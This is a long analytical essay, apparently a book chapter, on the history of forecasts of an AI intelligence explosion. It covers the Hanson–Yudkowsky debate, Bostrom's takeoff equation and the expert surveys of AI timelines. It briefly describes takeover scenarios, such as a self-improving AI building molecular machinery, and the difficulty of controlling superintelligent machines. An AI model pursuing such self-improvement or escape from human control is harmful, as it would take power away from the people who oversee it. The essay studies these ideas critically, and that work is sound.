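The length of a round matters as much as k. With k at 1.1, fifty rounds take fifty years if each lasts a year, but fifty days if each lasts a day. Yudkowsky illustrated this with the first man-made reactor, which Enrico Fermi ran in Chicago in 1942. Its k was 1.0006, and its output took two minutes to double because its growth depended on a small share of late-arriving neutrons. If the immediate neutrons alone had given the same k, the output would have doubled every tenth of a second. Similarly, for the same k, an AI that can rewrite its own software would improve much faster than one that has to wait for new chip factories. Yudkowsky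 therefore called a k slightly above one "combustion", comparable to ordinary economic growth, and kept "explosion" for a k well above one with quick reinvestment.

A constant k is also a strong assumption. If k starts at 1.1 but falls by 0.01 each round as the easy improvements run out, the gains peak at about 17 points in the eleventh and twelfth rounds and then shrink. To predict an explosion, a forecaster needs to know that k starts above one and that it stays there long enough to matter. (Nick Bostrom's later equation for takeoff speed expresses the same contest as a ratio, of effort to resistance.)

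### Yudkowsky's case

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013) reprints the posts from 2008. Yudkowsky argued that the processes that produced designs in Earth's history could rarely improve themselves. Natural selection produced cats, for example, but cats did not improve natural selection. Scientists build on earlier discoveries, but with the same kind of brain that the first farmers had. The rare inventions that did improve the process itself, such as sexual reproduction and science, were followed by much faster progress. In his view, an AI able to rewrite its own code would remove this restriction. He expected its growth to be either flat, if it was too weak to make useful changes, or explosive, with only a narrow range in between.

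Yudkowsky used computer chips to illustrate the point. If human researchers double computer speed every eighteen months and then become programs running on those computers, the next doubling takes nine months, the one after that takes four and a half, and computer speed becomes infinite after thirty-six months. He didn't believe this literally, since physical limits would intervene, but he thought any sensible account of how engineers improve chips implies that faster engineers would improve them faster.

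None of this shows that k is above one, and for that Yudkowsky relied mostly on comparing humans with chimpanzees. A human brain has about four times the volume of a chimpanzee's, but he thought most of the difference in ability came from better algorithms, because evolution can enlarge an organ quickly and would have produced humans much sooner if size had been enough. Natural selection made these improvements without foresight and, he argued, without needing exponentially more time for each one. Going from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as going from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. If improvements did not become steeply harder for natural selection on the way to human intelligence, he saw no reason to expect them to become sharply harder just beyond it.

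He made the argument more precise using brain size. The brain uses about 20% of the body's energy, so if extra thinking had been worth little to our ancestors, brains would have shrunk as they became more efficient, doing the same thinking with less tissue. They grew instead, so better algorithms must have made additional brain tissue more valuable. This is probably the best evidence in either man's writing for something like premise 4, since one improvement raised the return on another.

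But the evidence from human evolution comes from a single lineage, and natural selection improved the brains in that lineage, rather than the brains improving themselves. Part of the human advantage may also have been a one-time gain from accumulating knowledge across generations, a difficulty Yudkowsky himself discussed. The fossil record also cannot show how hard it is to go beyond human intelligence. On that question, Yudkowsky argued that the brain is visibly badly designed, with neurons that run at less than a millionth of the speed of transistors and reasoning that fails on simple problems. Hanson replied that he could tell when a car's bumper was too heavy without having any idea how to make a car.

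Yudkowsky also expected a single project to pull ahead. He thought AI projects would be more like species than countries, because their designs would be incompatible and their research secret. Hominids left chimpanzees behind because genetic improvements could not spread between species, whereas knowledge crosses borders and keeps leading countries from getting ever further ahead in technology. With high enough returns, a seven-day lead could grow into a gap that no rival could close. He was much less sure about speed, which might be anything from seconds to years, and he said that a two-year takeoff would still support his argument.

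### Hanson's case

Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, started from the record of economic growth. In a June 2008 post that Yudkowsky quotes, Hanson counted perhaps four past transitions to faster growth, which came with animal brains, humans, farming and industry. The last three are the easiest to compare. The doubling times below are rounded from his work on long-run growth.

| Era | Began about | Doubling time of the economy |
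|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 2 million years ago | 250,000 years |
| Farming | 10,000 years ago | 900 years |
| Industry | 200 years ago | 15 years |

Farming multiplied the growth rate by roughly 280, and industry multiplied it by another 60. If the next transition were similar in size, the world economy would double every three weeks to three months. In the post, Hanson gave a range of a week to a month, and he thought the transition would take a few years at most. He said another transition was already somewhat overdue and would be substantially overdue within a century.

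Two ratios are a small sample, and their size depends on treating farming and industry as the same kind of event. Yudkowsky mainly complained that everyone who took the outside view chose a different set of cases. Kurzweil extrapolated Moore's law, Hanson extrapolated economic eras, and someone else grouped the Singularity with failed prophecies of a new world. Yudkowsky also thought nobody could know enough to predict a doubling time between a month and a year, the range he took from another of Hanson's papers.

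Hanson's proposed mechanism was whole-brain emulation. Engineers would scan a particular human brain in detail and run a working model of it, or "em", on a computer. An employer could then add skilled workers almost immediately by buying hardware and copying a program, so the labour force could grow as fast as factories could make computers. This would require good scans, good models of brain cells and enough computing power, but not a theory of intelligence. Yudkowsky objected that Hanson was counting only extra workers, when the larger gains would come from making minds faster, bigger and above all better designed. Hanson replied that leaving something out of a model didn't mean he thought it was negligible.

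Hanson drew on the history of innovation to argue that a single runaway project was unlikely. He imagined a company, UberTool, that plans to improve a set of tools, use them to make better tools, and keep the results to itself until it can dominate most industries. The closest real example he knew was Douglas Engelbart, who in 1962 proposed using computers to build better tools for building tools. In 1968 Engelbart's team publicly demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. He had seen further ahead than almost anyone, but the team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Hanson concluded that useful tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few large ones, and that the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users.

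Hanson thought AI would develop in the same way. Most of a system's ability would come from its content, the many small pieces of knowledge it contains, and relatively little from its architecture, the few basic choices in its design. Developers would buy, copy and share content, and information would leak between firms. The whole AI industry might then grow very quickly without any one firm getting far ahead. One project could take over the world through better architecture only if it had a long series of powerful insights. He thought even twenty insights that each doubled the system's effectiveness, multiplying it about a million times, would be nowhere near enough.

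Hanson also distrusted arguments in which two things speed each other up. Usually dozens of factors change together and several such loops connect them, yet growth remains steadily exponential because other effects, such as diminishing returns, limit the loops. This does not rule out an explosion, but it means Yudkowsky must show that his loop is unusually strong.

### What each man would have accepted as evidence

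Hanson asked for evidence of a dense series of powerful insights into AI architecture, or for signs that natural selection had found such a series. In AI research he had seen endless variations on a few old ideas. He also wanted any new theory to be tested first on familiar cases, and thought Yudkowsky's did poorly on them. If changes to the process of design matter most, the largest jumps in history should coincide with those changes. Hanson thought that perhaps two of five dramatic events in the fossil record fitted this pattern, and he denied that writing caused farming or that scientific thinking by itself caused industry.

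Yudkowsky wanted each side to write down how ability grows with investment and then discard any curve that contradicted history. It would have counted against his view if each step of human evolution had taken ten times as long as the last, or if many AI systems had improved themselves slowly and steadily for a long time, since he expected such systems either to get stuck or to break through. He leaned towards a local takeoff, in which one project pulls ahead, but he had come to take a shared takeoff more seriously because of Hanson's arguments and because open-source chess programs improved faster when their developers shared algorithms.

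Hanson wanted a precedent, but Yudkowsky thought precedents could mislead when whatever was doing the improving had itself changed.

### What deep learning has shown

Yudkowsky's view of how people would build AI has held up badly. In 2008 he listed several plans that he thought let researchers avoid understanding intelligence, including buying a computer as powerful as the brain and running the most advanced neural network algorithms on it. He held that intelligence was mostly architecture and that architecture was mostly deep insight, though he did not say that all such plans must fail. Today's language models came from something close to the plan he criticised. Their designers did have important ideas, including the transformer, the 2017 network design that most of these models use, but companies then got much of the improvement by adding computing power and data. Nobody fully understands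 how the models work. Good had been closer in 1965, when he guessed that the first ultraintelligent machine would contain vast artificial neural circuitry and learn from reinforcement, much as a child does.

Hanson's complaint that AI systems were "starved for content" looks perceptive, since training them on most of the public internet helped enormously. He was also right that firms would stay close together. Several companies have built comparable models, and rivals have usually matched an advance within months or about a year. But he had admired Cyc, a project in which people entered common-sense facts by hand, whereas modern systems learn their content from data, as Yudkowsky's emphasis on the ability to learn would suggest. Firms also train large models mostly from scratch instead of trading parts. And Hanson expected brain emulation to bring about the next era, but AI has advanced a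 very long way while nobody has yet emulated a human brain.

Protein folding provides a more specific test. In Yudkowsky's 2013 scenario, an AI improves itself until it can predict protein structures, then uses custom proteins to build molecular machinery. DeepMind's AlphaFold largely solved the prediction problem for single proteins in 2020, but it was a specialised program that did not improve itself, and no takeoff followed. Designing molecular machines is much harder than predicting a protein's shape, so the scenario could still happen in some form, but Yudkowsky evidently overestimated how much general intelligence the prediction step required.

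The sharp division between stuck systems and runaway ones has not appeared either. In *3rd discussion*, a record of a later exchange with Yudkowsky, the AI researcher Richard Ngo argued that Yudkowsky had relied on the powerful abstraction of recursive self-improvement and paid too little attention to how messy it becomes in practice. As a result, Ngo said, Yudkowsky had left out the intermediate period in which people could learn and prepare. Yudkowsky nevertheless defended an abrupt takeoff against Paul Christiano in 2021. By 2026 AI was helping to speed up AI research at leading companies while people still directed much of the work, which is the kind of intermediate period Ngo described.

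An explosion would also produce that acceleration near its start. The table of returns shows that a k of 0.9 and a k of 1.1 look much alike in the first few rounds. Deep learning has weakened Yudkowsky's account of how the process would begin and which single project would own it, but it has not yet provided a measurement of the returns he and Hanson disagreed about.

### How AI researchers responded at the time

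While Hanson and Yudkowsky were arguing, the main scientific society for AI, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), was looking at the same question. Its president, Eric Horvitz, set up a panel in 2008 to consider the long-term future of the field. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 participants, including Tom Mitchell, Andrew Ng and Barbara Grosz. After several months of discussion by email and phone, they met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California, where molecular biologists had discussed the dangers of genetic engineering in 1975.

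In *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, Horvitz and Selman (2009) reported "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion, a coming singularity and any large-scale loss of control. The panel suggested telling the public that these radical outcomes were unlikely and explaining why scientists felt comfortable. Some members wanted research to define "intelligence explosion" better and to distinguish its kinds.

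The interim report is good evidence of what prominent researchers thought, but weak evidence about whether the argument is correct. It gives no probabilities and no count of dissenting members, and it does not identify a premise of Good's that the panel rejected. The co-chairs mentioned that AI scientists found their field's progress somewhat disappointing, which is a reason to expect human-level AI to arrive late but has little bearing on how fast machines would improve afterwards.

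Bart Selman, the other co-chair, later recalled in slides for a talk called *Intelligence Explosion* that the panel had seen no great urgency and had thought the warnings from outside AI alarmist and perhaps over-hyped. Five years later, he wrote, a good fraction of AI researchers felt differently. Good's argument had not changed in that time, and Selman attributed the shift mainly to progress in machine perception, which had finally started to work.

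Starting in 2011, Alexander Kruel, a blogger who was sceptical of the warnings, wrote individually to experts in AI and related fields. He asked when they expected human-level AI and how likely such a system was to make itself vastly superhuman within hours, within days or within five years. AI Impacts later counted replies from 37 people. Among those who gave a full set of dates, the median answers were 2025 for a 10% chance of human-level AI, 2035 for 50% and 2070 for 90%. The medians do not represent the field, because Kruel chose whom to ask and many people declined to give a year or disputed the question.

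The answers varied far more on speed than on dates. Nils Nilsson, an AI pioneer at Stanford, gave human-level AI a 50% chance of arriving by 2050. He put the chance of the leap to superhuman ability at 5% within hours, 50% within days and 90% within five years. Michael Littman, a leading reinforcement learning researcher, gave human-level AI a 50% chance of arriving by 2062 but put the chance of such a leap at essentially zero. He thought a mind could not greatly increase its intelligence by introspection, because it has to try things in the world and see what works.

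Nilsson and Littman differed by only twelve years on the date but disagreed almost completely about what would follow. Littman's reason is also a direct objection to premise 4. If each improvement has to wait for experiments, a cleverer machine may design the next improvement sooner but learn no sooner whether it works. Yudkowsky accepted that experiments could slow a fast mind down, but expected a sufficiently intelligent mind to need far fewer of them than people do.

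## Bostrom's Superintelligence and the response of machine learning researchers

Few people outside a small circle had read about the intelligence explosion until the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote a bestseller about it. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) asked how quickly machines would go beyond human level once they reached it, and whether anyone could control them afterwards. Over the next two years, several prominent machine learning researchers told journalists that such worries were premature. Much of the dispute was about when human-level AI would arrive, although the book's argument did not depend on a date.

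### What the book said about dates

Bostrom's main claim was that if machines reach roughly human level, they will probably go far beyond it soon afterwards. Since controlling them looks very difficult, he argued that people should start work on the problem early. He thought superintelligence somewhat likely to arrive this century, but he wrote in the preface that it was "no part of the argument" that a big breakthrough was near, or that anyone could predict its date with precision. Work on control will still seem less urgent to a reader who doesn't expect human-level AI until 2100.

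Bostrom was also wary of other people's forecasts. Since the 1940s, forecasters had been predicting human-level AI about twenty years ahead. He suggested that they liked this distance because it is close enough to attract attention but far enough away to allow for breakthroughs that nobody can yet describe. Twenty years may also be about as long as the forecaster's remaining career, which limits the embarrassment of being wrong. He mentioned Robin Hanson's record of economic growth, but said that his argument did not depend on it.

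### The equation for takeoff speed

Bostrom expressed the speed of improvement as a ratio:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power (O) is the amount of skilled design effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance (R) is how hard the system is to improve. The system's intelligence (I) grows at the rate dI/dt = O/R. Bostrom called the equation qualitative, since nobody had units for any of its terms. It is also true by definition, because recalcitrance is effort divided by the improvement it produces. It therefore can't be used to predict anything until someone specifies how O and R change as the system becomes more capable.

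The effort to improve the system can come from the system itself, the project building it, or the rest of the world. At first the system contributes almost nothing. Bostrom used the term "crossover" for the point where it begins to contribute more than everyone else combined. After that, any gain in the system's ability also adds substantially to the effort to improve it further.

His first worked case assumes that all the effort comes from the system, that this effort equals its intelligence (O = I), and that recalcitrance is a constant, k. Then dI/dt = I/k, so I = A·e^(t/k), where A is the starting level of intelligence. Intelligence therefore grows exponentially, with a doubling time of about 0.69k. If k is 26 months, for example, intelligence doubles every 18 months as long as the assumptions hold.

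In the second case, before the crossover, people supply a constant effort c and the system's intelligence I doubles every eighteen months, roughly the historical pace of computing. Constant effort can produce steady doubling only if each unit of effort achieves more as the system grows, so recalcitrance must be falling as 1/I. This gives dI/dt = cI. Around the crossover the system adds its own effort, and the equation becomes dI/dt = (c + I)I. Starting from I = c, the system takes 18 × log₂(2I/(c + I)) months to reach a level I. This time approaches eighteen months as I grows without limit, so the model reaches infinite intelligence eighteen months after the crossover, although Bostrom noted that physical limits would intervene first.

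Benthall (2017), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, added a case in which recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence. A more intelligent system then applies more effort to a problem that has become harder by the same proportion, so growth becomes linear. The table compares the three cases, with constants chosen so that the first doubling after the crossover takes the same time in each.

| Level reached, as a multiple of the level at crossover | Recalcitrance falls as 1/I | Recalcitrance is constant | Recalcitrance rises with I |
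|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7.5 months | 7.5 months | 7.5 months |
| 4 | 12 months | 15 months | 22 months |
| 8 | 15 months | 22 months | 52 months |
| 1,000 | just under 18 months | about 6 years | about 620 years |

Benthall wrongly wrote that Bostrom did not mention that recalcitrance could rise. Bostrom said that engineers often make the easiest improvements first, which raises recalcitrance, and he thought a fast or moderate takeoff was possible even if recalcitrance rose slightly. But recalcitrance does not rise in either of his worked examples, and the table shows how much that choice matters.

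Benthall also argued that recalcitrance must eventually rise for prediction, which is part of almost any intelligent task. A system can calculate more accurately only until it makes no errors, and faster only up to the limit of its hardware. It cannot improve its initial assumptions without evidence, which it has to get from the outside world. These limits are real, but Benthall did not estimate how far above human level they lie. Bostrom also expected a system to gain hardware and data during takeoff, which is consistent with Benthall's argument.

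The second case also has a weakness, because chip makers had to keep increasing their effort to sustain steady doubling. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, cite an economics paper that found that research productivity halved about every thirteen years. But recalcitrance in Bostrom's sense still falls steeply, because if effort has to double every thirteen years to sustain an eighteen-month doubling in capability, capability grows about 400-fold each time effort doubles.

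The step from capability to design effort seems weaker. A chip with twice as many transistors does not make its designers twice as productive. If the system's own effort grew only as the square root of its capability, capability in the model would reach infinity three years after the crossover. If effort grew as the tenth root, it would take fifteen years.

### Fast, moderate and slow takeoff

Bostrom measured takeoff from the point where a machine matches a typical adult to the point where it vastly exceeds the combined intellectual ability of humanity. He distinguished three speeds by how much time people would have to respond:

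- A **fast** takeoff lasts minutes, hours or days. People can do almost nothing except carry out plans they made beforehand.
- A **moderate** takeoff lasts months or years. Governments can apply the institutions they already have, but have little time to test new ones or settle difficult negotiations.
- A **slow** takeoff lasts decades or centuries. There is time to train experts and negotiate treaties, and better ideas will replace most of the early preparations.

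Bostrom did not rule out a slow takeoff but thought a fast or moderate one more likely. He admitted that nothing in history had transformed the world so quickly. The eighteen-month model describes a moderate takeoff by his definitions, and even that requires recalcitrance to keep falling.

Bostrom gave several reasons why recalcitrance might drop near human level. If a single missing insight were holding researchers up, finding it could take a system from well below human ability to well above it. A system that read as well as a ten-year-old, but at the speed of a computer, could get through the Library of Congress in a few weeks. A project whose program ran on a personal computer could buy thousands of times more computing power for a million dollars. He also repeated Yudkowsky's suggestion that the gap between a stupid person and Einstein looks large only to people, so AI might cross it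 in about a month.

Katja Grace, who ran an online reading group on the book, found this case weak. In *Superintelligence 6*, the group's 2014 discussion of the chapter, she asked why a machine that could read so fast would not have read most of the internet before reaching human level. She argued that developers would presumably also have bought plenty of hardware by then, if it was cheap and useful, and that these would be one-off gains in any case.

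She was right about reading, since companies trained language models on much of the public internet while the models were still far below human level at most work. The training used very large computers. Bostrom had foreseen this possibility, and wrote that a first human-level system running on expensive supercomputers would be hard to scale up cheaply.

Grace also doubted that the effort going into AI would grow enough. Suppose Google makes its search engine 10% faster, and its staff spend 0.5% of their time searching. They save 0.05% of their time, so the next improvement comes only 0.05% faster. A project reaches the crossover only when its product does most of the work of improving itself, which very few products have done. Bostrom expected investors and researchers to rush into a promising project before then. Grace checked this against renewable energy, where government funding rose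 sharply around 1980, and found surprisingly little effect on the measures of technical progress she looked at. This was a single example, and she chose it before seeing the results.

### The survey behind the book's dates

Bostrom based his dates mainly on a survey he had carried out with Vincent Müller, another philosopher. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) describes how the two wrote to four groups in 2012 and 2013 and asked when machines would match a typical person at most professions. They also asked how likely machines were to greatly surpass every human at most professions within two years, and within thirty years, of that point.

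| Group | Replies | 50% chance of human-level AI by (median) | Chance of superintelligence within 30 years of that (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 (49%) | 2048 | 60% |
| Conferences on AGI and its risks | 72 of 111 (65%) | 2040 | 90% |
| Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of about 250 (10%) | 2050 | 55% |
| The 100 most-cited living AI authors | 29 of 100 (29%) | 2050 | 50% |
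| All | 170 of 549 (31%) | 2040 | 75% |

The combined medians were 2022 for a 10% chance, 2040 for 50% and 2075 for 90%. The last date is a little too early, because Müller and Bostrom left out the 28 people who said the chance would never reach 90%.

The AGI group's large share of the replies strongly influenced the totals. The combined date of 2040 matches that group's, while the other three groups each gave a date close to 2050. The difference is larger for takeoff, where the AGI group gave a 90% chance of superintelligence within thirty years and the most-cited authors gave 50%. The two conference groups had also attended events that Müller or Bostrom had organised, so they knew who was running the survey.

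People who thought the subject foolish may not have replied. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a well-known critic of AI, refused to answer the questionnaire, calling it biased and a waste of time. Müller and Bostrom tried to measure the problem by picking 28 people who had not replied and pressing them to do so. Only three did. Two of them expected human-level AI earlier than their group's median, and one expected it later. Müller and Bostrom found no evidence that non-respondents expected later dates, but three replies are too few to settle the question.

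In the book, Bostrom warned that the samples behind these results were small and possibly unrepresentative. He drew only a "weak conclusion" from them, that human-level AI had a fairly sizeable chance of arriving by mid-century and some chance of arriving much sooner or much later. He thought the respondents had given too little weight to late dates, and that a 10% chance of no human-level AI by 2075, or even 2100, was too low. The median respondent gave superintelligence a 10% chance of following within two years of human-level AI, and Bostrom thought such a quick transition was more likely than the respondents did.

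### The dismissals of 2015 and 2016

Andrew Ng, a Stanford computer scientist who was then chief scientist of the Chinese internet company Baidu, made the best-known objection. He told a conference in March 2016 that worrying about killer robots is like worrying about overpopulation on Mars, as Higginbotham reported in *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job* (2016). A blog post, *Ng Discovers that Mars is Suddenly Overpopulated* (2023), quotes an earlier version, from 2015, in which he also said that intelligence and sentience are very different and that he saw no point in working now to stop AI "turning evil". He believed talk of evil robots distracted people from the more serious problem of job losses. In an article from the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2017), he said that AI might take hundreds or thousands of years to become sentient, if it ever did.

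According to Popular Science's *Why Artificial Intelligence Will Not Obliterate Humanity*, Yann LeCun, who directed AI research at Facebook, called human-level AI a difficult and perhaps hopeless goal, and therefore thought superintelligence was not worth discussing for the foreseeable future. Dileep George, co-founder of the AI company Vicarious, told the magazine that the field was a long way from building anything that should worry the public. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, told MIT Technology Review that machines "are still so stupid" despite researchers' efforts to make them slightly more intelligent. Like Geoffrey Hinton, he later became much more worried.

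These objections are mostly about when human-level AI will arrive, and the researchers had good reason to say that the systems they worked with were nowhere near it. Ng's point about sentience misses the book's argument, because Bostrom was worried about very capable machines pursuing badly chosen goals, whether or not they were conscious. The Mars comparison also assumes a slow takeoff. A Martian colony would take generations to become overcrowded, and its inhabitants would see it happening, while Bostrom claimed that people might have only months between human-level AI and far more capable AI.

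Michael Littman, one of the experts Alexander Kruel had questioned, made one of the few objections to the growth model itself. Polhemus (2015), in *Michael Littman Refutes "Doomsday" AI Fears In Live Science*, summarises an article in which Littman considered runaway intelligence in light of Moore's law and the NP-completeness of many problems that intelligence involves. In the worst case, the known methods for solving such problems exactly can take twice as long each time the problem grows by one element. Doubling the computing power allows a system to handle only one more element, so exponential growth in hardware brings only steady progress. In Bostrom's terms, recalcitrance rises very steeply. The objection is serious for tasks that need exact answers in the worst case but much weaker for the many tasks where a good approximation is enough, and people cannot solve large NP-complete problems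 exactly either.

The machine learning professor Neil Lawrence objected in *Review of Superintelligence* (2016) that terms such as "Bayesian rational agent", which have precise meanings in his field, made the book's often woolly argument look technical. In *Machine Learning Futures 6* (2016), he gave an example of self-improvement that had already happened. Machine tools made more precise tools than any human hand could, and those tools made even better ones, until physical limits slowed progress. Engineers can measure that progress because precision has a definition, but Bostrom's book has no comparable definition of intelligence, so nobody can measure recalcitrance or say which column of the table applies.

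### The researchers who took it seriously

Journalists often presented the dismissals as the view of the whole field. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, replied in 2015 with *AI Researchers On AI Risk*, a Slate Star Codex post listing researchers who disagreed. They included Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, as well as David McAllester, Richard Sutton, Jürgen Schmidhuber, Marcus Hutter, Murray Shanahan and Shane Legg. Many were vague about dates. McAllester recalled John McCarthy putting human-level AI between five and five hundred years away, and thought this uncertainty was a reason to consider the risk. Sutton saw a significant chance of human-level AI within his audience's lifetimes.

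Alexander's list shows that the press had left out distinguished researchers, but not how common their view was, because he chose people who had made such statements. He also thought the two sides were closer than they sounded. The sceptics kept saying that human-level AI was nowhere near and that banning AI research would be foolish, and he and the leaders of the AI risk movement agreed on both points.

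The Future of Life Institute's January 2015 open letter on research priorities for safe and beneficial AI supports Alexander's view. The blog post *Review of "Artificial Intelligence: Rise of the Machines"* (2015) names LeCun, Hinton, Bengio, Peter Norvig, Eric Horvitz, Oren Etzioni and Ilya Sutskever among the signatories. LeCun could describe human-level AI as perhaps hopeless and still sign, because the letter called for research and did not commit signatories to a date or takeoff speed.

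### Etzioni's survey and the reply

Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, tried to settle the matter with a survey of his own, which AI Impacts describes in *Etzioni 2016 survey*. In March 2016 AAAI, the society behind the 2009 Asilomar panel, sent one question on his behalf to 193 of its Fellows, who have a long record of significant work in the field. Etzioni quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", and asked when "we" would achieve it. Eighty Fellows (41%) replied.

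| Answer | Share | Number of Fellows |
|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% | 0 |
| In the next 10 to 25 years | 7.5% | 6 |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 54 |
| Never | 25% | 20 |

Etzioni published the results in MIT Technology Review that September, under a headline denying that experts saw superintelligent AI as a threat to humanity. He treated anything more than 25 years away as beyond the foreseeable horizon. By that definition, 92.5% of the Fellows thought superintelligence was nothing to worry about yet.

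Stuart Russell had been one of the 54 who answered "more than 25 years", but he was still worried. He and the political scientist Allan Dafoe replied in the same magazine with *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. They pointed out that Etzioni had not asked about danger, whereas Müller and Bostrom had. More than half of the most-cited authors who replied to the earlier survey had seen at least a 15% chance that human-level AI would turn out badly for humanity. Dafoe and Russell also objected to ignoring a risk because it is more than 25 years away, since the same reasoning would dismiss climate change. They noted that Etzioni could just as well have reported that 75% of experts thought superintelligence inevitable.

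Their reply is convincing. The third category covers both 2042 and the year 3000, so it includes people with very different views. The question also asked for a date but not for probabilities, so someone who saw a 30% chance of superintelligence by 2041 would still have chosen "more than 25 years". The most-cited authors in the earlier survey estimated an even chance of human-level AI by 2050, and only an even chance of superintelligence within thirty years after that. Most people with such views would have given the same answer as Russell. According to the Future of Humanity Institute, a more detailed comparison by Dafoe and Russell found the two surveys similar.

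Dafoe and Russell's argument does not apply to the quarter of respondents who answered "never". In the earlier survey, only 4% had said that the chance of human-level AI would never reach 50%. The two figures are not directly comparable, because Etzioni asked about superintelligence, a much higher bar, but they suggest that a substantial minority of senior researchers rejected the possibility of superintelligence altogether.

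Etzioni responded on 2 November 2016. He apologised for quoting an anonymous Fellow who likened Bostrom to Donald Trump, and said he had also apologised to Bostrom. He said that he, Dafoe and Russell agreed that people should judge the risk of AI from data and that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work. He wrote of their remaining differences only that "time will tell", and did not defend his use of the 25-year category.

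The first ten years ended in March 2026 without superintelligence as Bostrom defined it, so all 80 Fellows were right about that period. The second period, which only six of them chose, runs until 2041. Etzioni later proposed warning signs that AGI was near. The forum post *New article from Oren Etzioni* lists them, including fully self-driving cars and limited versions of the Turing test, such as the Winograd schemas, in which a program must work out what a pronoun refers to. Language models have since largely solved those puzzles, and driverless taxis carry passengers in several American cities.

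### Whether the survey lent authority to older arguments

Fisher and Severini, two political scientists, criticise Bostrom's use of experts on historical grounds. They note that he distanced himself from the Singularity arguments of Vinge and Kurzweil and turned to surveys for his dates. But the experts had probably absorbed those arguments. In that case, the survey gave the old forecasts "an air of scientific credibility" and hid where they came from. Fisher and Severini add that about 68% of the replies came from people at conferences that the survey's organisers had run.

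Some evidence supports this. One researcher on Alexander's list, the robot vision professor Andrew Davison, had written that he began to take the singularity seriously in 2006, partly from reading books such as Kurzweil's. Luke Muehlhauser suspected a similar influence on expert surveys in general. But Fisher and Severini do not show what the 170 respondents had read. The most-cited authors were probably the least exposed to Singularity writing, and their date was only ten years later than the AGI group's. If Kurzweil's ideas shaped the answers, the effect was probably clearer for takeoff, where the two groups differed by 40 percentage points.

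Fisher and Severini also make Bostrom sound more certain than he was. They say he concluded that human-level AI was likely by mid-century, "if not 'considerably sooner'". Bostrom gave it a fairly sizeable chance of arriving by mid-century and a non-trivial chance of arriving "considerably sooner or much later", but they left out "or much later".

The criticism applies better to the survey paper, where Müller and Bostrom wrote that the experts thought superintelligence was likely to come in a few decades. The most-cited authors had not said that. Alexander also repeated the combined figures, which included the opinions of people at two AGI conferences. He warned about sampling bias, but concluded from them that most AI researchers saw a good chance of having to deal with the problem within about a generation.

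### Whose views the book changed

Fisher and Severini report that the book greatly influenced elite opinion, and list endorsements from Sam Altman, Bill Gates, Elon Musk and Peter Thiel. Endorsements show approval, which is weaker evidence of influence than an account of what each person believed before and after reading the book. In January 2015, Gates described his position by placing himself closer to Musk and the computer scientist Bill Joy than to Google, which sounds at least partly like deference.

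Russell credited Bostrom and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro with explaining how badly chosen goals could make capable machines dangerous. He did not say that their argument had changed his forecast. Davison described changing his mind, but named Kurzweil's book rather than Bostrom's. Legg had held his forecast since about 1999.

Some of the researchers also influenced the book. In the acknowledgements, Bostrom thanks Russell, Legg, Hutter, Schmidhuber and Shanahan for discussions, five of the ten living researchers on Alexander's list. He also names Musk and Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind with Legg. Their later support is therefore not independent confirmation of the argument, and it is poor evidence that the book converted them. The book's effect on other researchers is hard to isolate because it appeared in the same years as the progress in machine perception that Bart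 Selman credited for their growing concern.

Ng and LeCun have both since shortened their forecasts but remain unconvinced about the danger. In 2017 Ng spoke of hundreds or thousands of years, but in a 2023 talk at Stanford he said AGI was decades away. LeCun, who had called human-level AI perhaps hopeless, wrote in October 2024 that it would take several years, if not a decade. He still rejected the idea that such machines would threaten humanity's existence, and argued that they would need designs quite different from today's language models.

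## Surveys of AI researchers since 1973

The surveys by Müller and Bostrom and by Etzioni each had fewer than 200 respondents. Since 2016, Katja Grace and her colleagues have asked thousands of machine learning researchers nearly identical questions. The year by which respondents saw a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) hardly changed between 2016 and 2022. It then moved thirteen years earlier in a little over a year, during which OpenAI released ChatGPT. Changing the wording of the question can move the date by even more, so it is unclear how firmly respondents hold any particular date.

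### Michie's poll and the collected predictions

*Machines and the Theory of Intelligence* (Michie, 1973), published in Nature in February 1973, reports the oldest known survey on human-level AI, a poll of 67 British and American computer scientists in or close to the field. According to AI Impacts' *Michie Survey*, roughly similar numbers expected human-level intelligence in 20 years, in 50 years and later than that. Respondents were also split over whether the risk of a "takeover" by AI was negligible or substantial, and far fewer thought it overwhelming. Michie, of the University of Edinburgh, gave few details of the method and may not have run the poll himself.

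Most of these 67 researchers don't deserve early AI researchers' reputation for wild optimism. In *Michie and overoptimism*, Grace (2015) pointed out that after four decades almost three quarters of their predictions had not been proved wrong. The deadline for the 50-year predictions passed in 2022, so only the most cautious group can still be right.

People who publish a prediction may differ from people who answer a questionnaire. In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), Armstrong and Sotala studied a database of 257 published statements about AI going back to 1950, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single year. He used the midpoint if the predictor gave a range, the year by which the predictor saw a 50% chance of AI if one was given, and the median estimate if the source collected several experts' opinions. Some predictors had dated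 only a partial AI or a superintelligence. He left those dates unchanged because the two kinds were about equally common.

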